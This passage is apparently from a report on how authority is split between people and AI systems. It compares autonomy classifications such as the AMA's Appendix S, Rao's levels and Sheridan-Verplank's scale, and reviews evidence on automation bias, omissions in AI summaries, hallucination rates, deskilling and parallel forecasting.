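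Augmentative software used to require a doctor's interpretation and report in every case, but the AMA's revised table makes this "Conditional", because the doctor may already be doing the work under another code, such as one for a consultation. The panel also made it harder for software to qualify as autonomous. The earlier text gave the likelihood of a disease process as an example of an autonomous conclusion, while the new one lists "likelihood of" among phrases typical of assistive software. A program that reported only a 70 per cent likelihood of disease could arguably have qualified as autonomous, the highest class, under the earlier text, but might now qualify only as assistive, the lowest.

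The three examples in the table stayed at the same levels. The revision seems to have been an attempt to find better reasons for classifications the panel already accepted.

### Three outputs, step by step

The AMA defines the levels but provides no flow chart for assigning systems to them. *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a critique on Bruce Quinn's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, reconstructs one. Two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the critique. Its flow chart first asks whether the output contains a derived parameter, then whether it contains a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, and finally who has to act for the treatment to happen.

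Suppose a program circles a shadow on a chest scan to show the radiologist where to look. It doesn't produce a score or an index, or name a disease. The radiologist interprets the shadow and writes the report, so the software is assistive. If the program also produced a malignancy score, that score would be a derived parameter, and the applicant would have to justify classifying it as augmentative.

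Suppose a program takes an electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, and computes a cardiac risk score of 38 out of 100. The score is a number, it differs in kind from the voltages in the recording, and producing it takes more than simple arithmetic. It contains no diagnosis or treatment. Under the definitions, the program is augmentative if the applicant can show that the score contributes to patient care.

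But the AMA's own example of assistive software is an algorithm that assesses the risk of cardiac dysfunction from an electrocardiogram. The critique points out that "risk for" appears among the assistive phrases and "risk scores" among the augmentative outputs. The AMA may mean that a warning of possible disease is assistive and a validated score is augmentative. That would be sensible, but the AMA doesn't state this rule, and an applicant could try to choose a class by rewording the report. The AMA's example of augmentative software is clearer. The software estimates fractional flow reserve, a measure of how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart, without an invasive test. Cardiologists already use this measure, so a developer can compare the software's estimates with theirs.

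The third output is an insulin dose. A program reads a patient's glucose sensor, predicts how the patient's glucose will change and adjusts the dose that a pump delivers. The prediction is a derived parameter, the new dose is a treatment, and nobody has to approve the change, so the software is autonomous at Level III. If it sent the doctor an alert and waited a reasonable time before changing the dose, it would be at Level II. If it only recommended the dose, it would be at Level I.

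Level II becomes harder to distinguish from Level III as the wait before the software acts gets shorter. The critique describes software that issues an alert and goes ahead after 30 seconds, and calls the case undecidable. The word "reasonable" in the definition helps somewhat, since 30 seconds gives a sleeping doctor no real opportunity to respond, but the panel must still decide how long is long enough.

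A simpler pump, which stops the insulin whenever the sensor reading falls below a fixed number, is harder to place. It derives no parameter, which suggests the assistive class, but it acts on the patient without anyone's approval, which suggests Level III. The critique uses a similar example to argue that the AMA has combined two questions, what the output is and what the doctor does, and that the classes work only when both answers fit the same class. This is a good objection, because even a crude rule can have complete control of a treatment.

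Quinn raised another hard case in February 2026, before the revision, in Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). A 2018 Medicare coverage decision requires gene-sequencing reports on tumours to name the mutations driving the cancer and the recommended drug. Finding those mutations among millions of DNA fragments looks augmentative, but recommending a drug looks autonomous. The revised definitions suggest an answer, because under them autonomous software also derives parameters. A report that recommends a drug would be autonomous, at Level I, if no professional helped produce the recommendation, but not if a pathologist checked it first. Laboratories have billed for such tests since 2015, though their classification remains unsettled.

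The AMA also declines to define AI. This doesn't affect the classification, since a simple regression and a large neural network that produce the same risk score belong in the same class. But applicants have to consult Appendix S only if their service uses AI, and Quinn describes how panel members could disagree about whether a particular service does. The critique suggests dropping the term and referring to software outputs instead.

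### Where Appendix S and Rao diverge

Rao's 2016 test takes no account of whether an output is a score or a diagnosis. It depends on who can settle the matter.

| What the software does | Class in Appendix S | Level under Rao's 2016 test |
|---|---|---|
| Circles a shadow, which a radiologist interprets | Assistive | Assisted |
| Computes a risk score, which a cardiologist weighs with other evidence | Augmentative | Augmented |
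| Recommends sending a patient to an eye specialist, and a doctor accepts or rejects the advice | Autonomous, Level I | Augmented |
| Changes an insulin dose after an alert unless a doctor stops it | Autonomous, Level II | Autonomous, with the doctor on the loop |
| Changes an insulin dose without waiting | Autonomous, Level III | Autonomous |
| Computes a risk score, and the hospital admits everyone above 60 without further review | Augmentative, judging by the output | Autonomous |

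The clearest disagreement is over Level I. The AMA's example is software that examines photographs of the retina, typically for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The AMA calls the software autonomous because it reaches its conclusion without a doctor. But a doctor must still decide whether to follow the recommendation, so under Rao's test the software contributes a judgment to a decision it doesn't control.

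The AMA's usage makes sense for billing. A specialist would otherwise interpret the retinal photograph, so it matters to an insurer whether software did it. The same label could badly mislead a hospital manager who wanted to know whether any doctor would see the case before treatment.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The software only computes a score, but the hospital's admission rule gives that score complete authority. The AMA says the class depends partly on the output's role in clinical care, so an applicant might classify the score and the admission rule together as autonomous. But if the developer applied for a code before any hospital had written such a rule, the application would not mention the rule.

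### Ten levels and four stages

Appendix S and Rao's scheme both give a system a single label. An older scale with more steps comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people on the surface could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer. Later researchers usually give its ten levels as follows.

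| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to consider that necessary |
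| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the bicycle maker's planner is on holiday, a level 5 system orders nothing, while a level 6 system orders 10,000 sets of parts. The AMA's Level I is close to level 4 or 5 on this scale, and its Level II is close to level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what people find out afterwards, which Rao doesn't address. An aviation article on SKYbrary uses the scale to argue that keeping controllers and pilots "in the loop" is a matter of degree.

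The ten levels mainly concern the choice and the action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. According to *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), each stage can have any of the ten levels. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a program that carries out an action entirely by itself after a person has chosen it (level 10), but only suggests what the data mean (level 4).

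The retinal software is a good system to rate this way. Suppose a clinic assistant takes the photographs, the software examines them and recommends for or against referral, and a doctor decides and makes the appointment.

| Stage | What happens | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The assistant takes the photographs | 1 |
| Analysing | The software examines them and reports its findings | 7 |
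| Choosing | The software recommends a referral, and the doctor decides | 4 |
| Acting | The doctor makes the appointment | 1 |

The analysis gets a 7 because the AMA requires autonomous software to report its derived parameters. The ratings are rough, since the wording of the ten levels fits choosing much better than taking photographs. Even so, the profile of 1, 7, 4 and 1 shows that people do all the work at two of the four stages, which the label "autonomous, Level I" does not show. If the assistant takes a blurred photograph, the recommendation may be wrong even though the software works as intended, and a doctor who sees only the recommendation may have no way to tell.

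A second clinic could use the same software but let it book the appointment automatically unless the doctor cancelled by the evening. Choosing would rise to level 6 and acting to about level 7, while the first two stages would stay the same. Comparing the clinics stage by stage would show where the second had given the software more authority.

Separate ratings also show how software can shape a decision that a person formally controls. If a program selects the sales records that the bicycle planner reads, it may strongly influence the forecast without suggesting a number. National Defense University describes this happening in military intelligence, where early systems narrowed the options before any human review began.

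It is less clear whether such ratings predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators do. They write of "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. For example, a modern camera can set its own focus and exposure and still let the photographer change either. The four stages are useful for describing who does what, whether or not they predict the results.

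### Eight axes, and the role of the user

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight axes. The first two measure how far the developers left the system to work out its own methods and how well it adapts to change. Two more measure the range and complexity of its tasks, and another two measure the variety and pace of change in its surroundings. The last two measure how little human intervention the system needs and how little human monitoring it gets. A radar chart displays the eight ratings as a shape.

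Scoring intervention and monitoring separately is the main improvement for questions about authority. Suppose the bicycle maker's software places orders without approval while the planner watches every order on a screen. The software scores high on independence from intervention and low on independence from oversight. If the planner read a yearly report instead of watching, only the second score would rise. In Rao's scheme, the software would be autonomous in both cases.

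Porter and colleagues also argue that single scales do not transfer between industries. A car at driving Level 3 has a person as its fallback, but a ship at Level 3 on one maritime scale does not. They add that a low number can make a risky system sound safe, such as one that works in an unpredictable environment or by methods that nobody specified in detail.

This detail makes systems harder to compare. Six possible scores on each of eight axes allow 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles. Two people can easily agree which of two systems has more authority on a single scale, but they may not agree on how to compare two radar charts. Sixteen people evaluated INSYTE, seven in a first round and nine after revisions. That was enough to find confusing descriptions, but too few to show that different users would reliably produce the same profile.

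*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. AI agents are programs that use tools such as a web browser to complete tasks. The paper illustrates all five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At the first level, the user is an operator who plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of an article. At the second, the user is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can edit anything it writes or take over its tasks. At the third, the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to make them directly. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission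 for an important step. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the logs and switch the agent off.

The operator level corresponds to assisted intelligence and the observer level to autonomous intelligence. The three roles in between divide Rao's middle level more finely, although an approver who reviews only a few risky steps is close to the autonomous end. The distinction between a collaborator and a consultant is particularly useful because both give their views, but only the collaborator can take the work back.

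Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make separately from capability. Rao's levels can also be chosen this way. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a deleted database is just as hard to recover if a user approved the deletion.

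Risk managers have begun to use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. But the names can cause confusion. The consultant in Feng and colleagues' third level is the user, whereas Level 2 of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues is "AI as a consultant", in which the AI gives the advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out the two scales side by side. A buyer told that a product works "at consultant level" would need to ask whether the consultant is the AI or the user.

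Feng and colleagues also propose a test, called assisted evaluation, for assigning an agent to a level. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a group of tasks without help. If it passes, it is at the fifth level. If it fails, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure is practical, but its ratings depend on an agent's ability as well as its design. Two agents with identical rules about asking for permission could get different ratings because one is worse at the tasks and needs more help. The procedure also measures how much involvement an agent needs from its users, who may put in much less thought than that. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem at the fourth level, where they warn of "meaningless rubber stamping".

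### Measuring the effective level

The critique of Appendix S discusses the case of a doctor who must sign a report but almost never changes the software's recommendation. The software formally stays at Level I, but an observer could find its effective level by measuring how often doctors agree with it, how long they spend on each case, and how often they overrule it when it is wrong.

The rate of agreement is the easiest measure to collect. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic was explaining why it preferred a mode with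 fewer requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked poorly. It also acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve those too.

A made-up example shows why agreement is not enough. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong. One reviewer rejects 24 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 6 good ones. Another rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both agree with the software 97 per cent of the time, but the second catches only about one error on average. A very high rate of agreement is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

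Time per case can rule out careful review but can't prove it. A doctor who approves a recommendation in three seconds has not read a four-page patient history, but one who takes five minutes may have read it or may have been interrupted. Experts also recognise some cases almost immediately. Comparing a reviewer's times across cases is therefore more informative. If difficult or unusual cases take no longer than routine ones, the reviewer is probably not examining them.

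The best evidence comes from cases in which the observer knows that the machine is wrong. A hospital could take old scans for which later tests established the diagnosis, add incorrect recommendations to some of them, and give them to its doctors along with correct ones. It would then calculate two rates:

- the share of wrong recommendations that the doctors reject
- the share of correct recommendations that they reject

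The first reviewer in the example has rates of 80 per cent (24 of 30) and about 0.6 per cent (6 of 970). The second has 3 per cent for both. The gap between the two rates measures how well a reviewer tells good recommendations from bad ones. If the gap is zero, the review adds nothing, however many recommendations the reviewer rejects, and the software is close to autonomous in practice.

In such a test, the doctors must have the evidence that would reveal the error, because otherwise a failure to reject it shows only that they lacked information. Doctors who know about the test may be more alert than usual. Small samples also give imprecise results. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors could plausibly have a long-run detection rate anywhere between about 63 and 90 per cent. Anyone who plants errors in live cases needs a second check to stop the errors from reaching a patient.

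A system's formal level is not enough to establish how much authority the AI has in practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* compares several systems at level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one option. Some of the studies found automation bias among experts and others did not. Courts and regulators face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether human involvement was real.

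For a person on the loop, the observer has to count interventions instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. The interruptions suggest that many experienced users were still watching, even though a count of approvals alone would suggest they had given up control. To tell whether they stepped in at the right moments, the observer would also need a record of what the agent was doing at the time.

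## What can go wrong when the AI only assists?

A person who has the authority to make every decision can still lose control of the result, because each decision depends on what the person sees and can check. The bicycle maker's planner has sole authority over the forecast, but may confidently write down the wrong number if the software's summary leaves out a large cancelled order. People who work with AI may follow a wrong suggestion, miss what the software did not flag, decide from an incomplete summary, or lose the skill they need to check its work.

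Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can often compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. Some of the software in these studies suggested answers, which is close to augmented intelligence, but the doctors were always free to ignore it.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of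 the other 40.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced, 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced and 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the medical evidence, also points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than software in clinical use makes, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

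People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

More recent trials have planted errors in advice from language models. Qazi and colleagues report one in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

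The doctors with the altered recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. The training was not enough to prevent these lower scores, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken the course.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones software really makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues used a model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 736 answers, 110 went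 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. This doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because a physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to think that the sources supported it.

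AI advice can also cause more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Following the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold, 25 per cent, in only 67 of 560 assessments. Those changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their estimates worse when they did.

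Experience seems to help, though how much varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans on which the software falsely marked an aneurysm as unremarkable 63.3 per cent of the time without AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3 per cent of the time both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

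### Missing what the software did not flag

Someone reading a scan can examine and reject a wrong mark made by the software, but no mark draws their attention to a tumour the software has missed.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later, they read the mammograms again with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the software did not mark. The median share of these cancers that the readers caught fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

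The readers coped better with false alarms. On the 14 cases without cancer that the software marked, they correctly ruled out cancer 39 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent without AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers that the software missed, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. That suggests a less thorough search, but the change is small and probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

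Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers. The round with AI always came second, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have affected the results. The study shows that a missing mark can mislead experienced readers, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a different eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible, because marks help when they are in the right place but may do harm when they draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere.

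Ignoring the software can also lead to mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 1,760 readings in which AI read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly marked.

### Deciding from a summary that left something out

A careful reader can still find what the software missed on a scan, but reading a summary won't reveal what the software left out. If software condenses a month of letters from retailers into one page and omits the six new shops, nothing on the page will look wrong to the planner.

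Omissions are the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records, according to *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026). The researchers built a program that searches the original notes for important facts missing from a summary, and two doctors reviewed its findings for 25 hospital admissions. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions that at least one doctor confirmed. The average would be lower if both doctors had to agree, but the program may also have overlooked some omissions.

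*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyses 147 comments from ten doctors who used AI summaries of patients' charts in their everyday work. Most of the feedback was positive. When the doctors reported inaccuracies, they complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented facts. They could only report the omissions they noticed, so the comments probably understate how often the summaries left information out.

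A second language model is not yet a reliable check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares eight ways of using language models to check clinical notes. Given an intact note and an altered one, these methods told them apart 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the alteration added or changed a fact, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it removed one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

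A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether 300 extracts from large American companies' quarterly reports were good, neutral or bad news for investors. The models' verdicts changed in 7.0 per cent of cases when they reread the full text, and in 31.5 per cent when they read an AI summary about 4 per cent as long. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the originals but only 9 per cent in the summaries. Restoring the missing context recovered the original verdict in 37 per cent of the changed cases, while adding the same number of other facts recovered it in 16 to 19 per cent. Asking the summarising model to preserve context cut changed verdicts to 21.2 per cent. The study tested only models as readers, and a human analyst might have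 noticed that a summary was suspiciously simple and opened the report.

Summaries can also influence people. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of products on Amazon, in random order. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, and participants often underestimated that influence. But the reviews had about as much influence whether people read them first or second, which suggests that reading the original material can still correct a first impression.

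Human summaries can also be incomplete. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's version higher overall than a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the human summaries contained a significant omission. The planner would face some of the same risk if an assistant condensed the letters.

### When the tool guesses

When a tool declines to answer a question, its user knows to look the answer up, but when it guesses, the user has to work out which answers need checking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI's 2025 paper, describes a model that was asked to give one person's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asking again can expose this kind of guess, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time.

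Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis kept this definition in version 1.1 of the test, which it launched in October 2026 with results for 86 models. A lower rate is better. A model would have a rate of zero if it declined every question it could not answer correctly, and 100 per cent if it always guessed and never gave a partial answer.

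The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it doesn't get a question right. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gives 60 wrong answers and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 60 per cent, but only about 6 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model that also got 900 right but had a rate of 4 per cent would give four wrong answers and decline 96.

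The first model's user has to check 960 answers to find the 60 mistakes, while the second model's user has to look up 96 questions but can accept the other 904 answers with an error rate below half of one per cent. A model that guesses may still make fewer mistakes overall if it answers many more questions correctly, so a buyer needs to know its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models without search tools or supplied documents, so its rates don't show how often a model will guess when given a patient's record.

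### Losing the skill to check

Catching any of these errors requires someone who can still do the work unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) started much of the recent debate about deskilling with a study of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

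According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But without a control group, the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because the patients or something else at the centres may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

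A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
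|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often and two stayed about the same.

This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial could also have missed a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection over three years. But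 doctors gain experience in three years, which could hide some deskilling.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American doctors feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though this figure does not show how many actually lost them. Others think that some skills can safely disappear. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology had improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without opening the patient up. His argument works where better technology also provides the fallback, but it is less reassuring where doctors have to catch the technology's mistakes.

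### Why assistance can still be worth having

Assistance often raises average accuracy even when it adds some new errors. The best evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent without raising the rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

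Some studies that looked for automation bias found very little. In the pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, partly because the software was wrong only 120 times. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, although such a test might miss a few serious mistakes.

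A simple formula helps to reconcile these results with the experiments on wrong advice. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy when it is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. The average change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*g* − *al*, which is positive when *a* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). Suppose that right advice increases accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice reduces it by 32, the fall that Taib and colleagues found for missed cancers. The AI then helps on average if it is wrong in fewer than about 13.5 per cent of cases. Dratsch and colleagues made the advice wrong in 30 per cent of the test cases and Qazi and colleagues in 50 per cent, so their experiments can show that errors do serious harm without showing that software that is rarely wrong does harm overall.

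Even if the software improves results on average, it can harm patients whose cancer a doctor would have found without it. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom harms, so the shortage of strong evidence of harm does not prove safety.

### Do the remedies work?

Having the software explain itself does not always help people spot bad reasoning. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A possible reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the software reached its answer. Citations raised a similar problem in Chanda and colleagues' experiment,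 where physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

Showing users confidence scores has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a confidence score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

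The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The score for each case was also the average from three language models of different families, which in effect gave second opinions on the advice. These models may catch an error that researchers have inserted more easily than one that they all tend to make. If they miss a shared error, a green light could make the doctor less careful.

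Another approach is to make people stop and think before they accept advice, but the evidence for forced pauses is indirect and not very encouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial in which Sherbino and colleagues found that "cognitive forcing strategies", or deliberate checks on one's own reasoning, did not reduce diagnostic bias. That trial predates advice from language models, but many diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge, as Sánchez notes, and a pause does not fill those gaps. A pause may work better with a specific task attached. Wang and colleagues cite a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Even short pauses add up, since 30 seconds on each of 200 cases takes 100 minutes.

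The last remedy is for people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that a radiologist who reads a scan before the software's marks appear can complete a normal search. This should help with findings that the software misses. But people can still abandon a correct answer once they see wrong advice, as some of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did. It is also unclear whether the order matters much when doctors use language models for diagnosis. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

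When people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, they leave a record of their unaided answer. A hospital can use these records to count how many errors the AI corrects and how many it introduces, and to check whether its doctors' unaided answers are getting worse. The main drawback is that someone has to do the whole job unaided every time. Even advice shown during the task can slow people down. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A screening programme that required two full human readings before anyone saw the marks would probably lose most of the time that AI saved in Sweden.

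## What is gained when people and machines forecast in parallel?

In parallel forecasting, a person and a machine each forecast the same quantity without seeing the other's forecast, and someone then compares or combines the two. The gain depends on how different their mistakes are. If the bicycle planner's forecast is too high and the model's is too low, the average is closer to the truth than at least one of them, and often closer than both. When both make the same mistakes, averaging helps little and can make a good machine forecast worse. Keeping both forecasts also lets the company check whether its planner improves accuracy.

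### Two forecasts made apart

In one possible procedure, the bicycle maker's planner starts the quarter by writing down a forecast of that quarter's bicycle sales, with a few lines of reasons, and files it where nobody can change it. The model forecasts the same figure on the same day. A third person, perhaps the head of purchasing, opens the two forecasts only after both are finished. If the numbers are close, the company averages them. If they are far apart, the head of purchasing asks why before settling on a number, which may mean choosing one of the forecasts. When the quarter ends, the company scores the planner's forecast, the model's forecast and the final number against actual sales.

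In judgmental adjustment, the model forecasts first and the planner changes whatever looks wrong. This takes less work than forecasting in parallel, because a planner with 400 products can skip the 350 that look fine. But people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the company never learns what the planner would have forecast alone.

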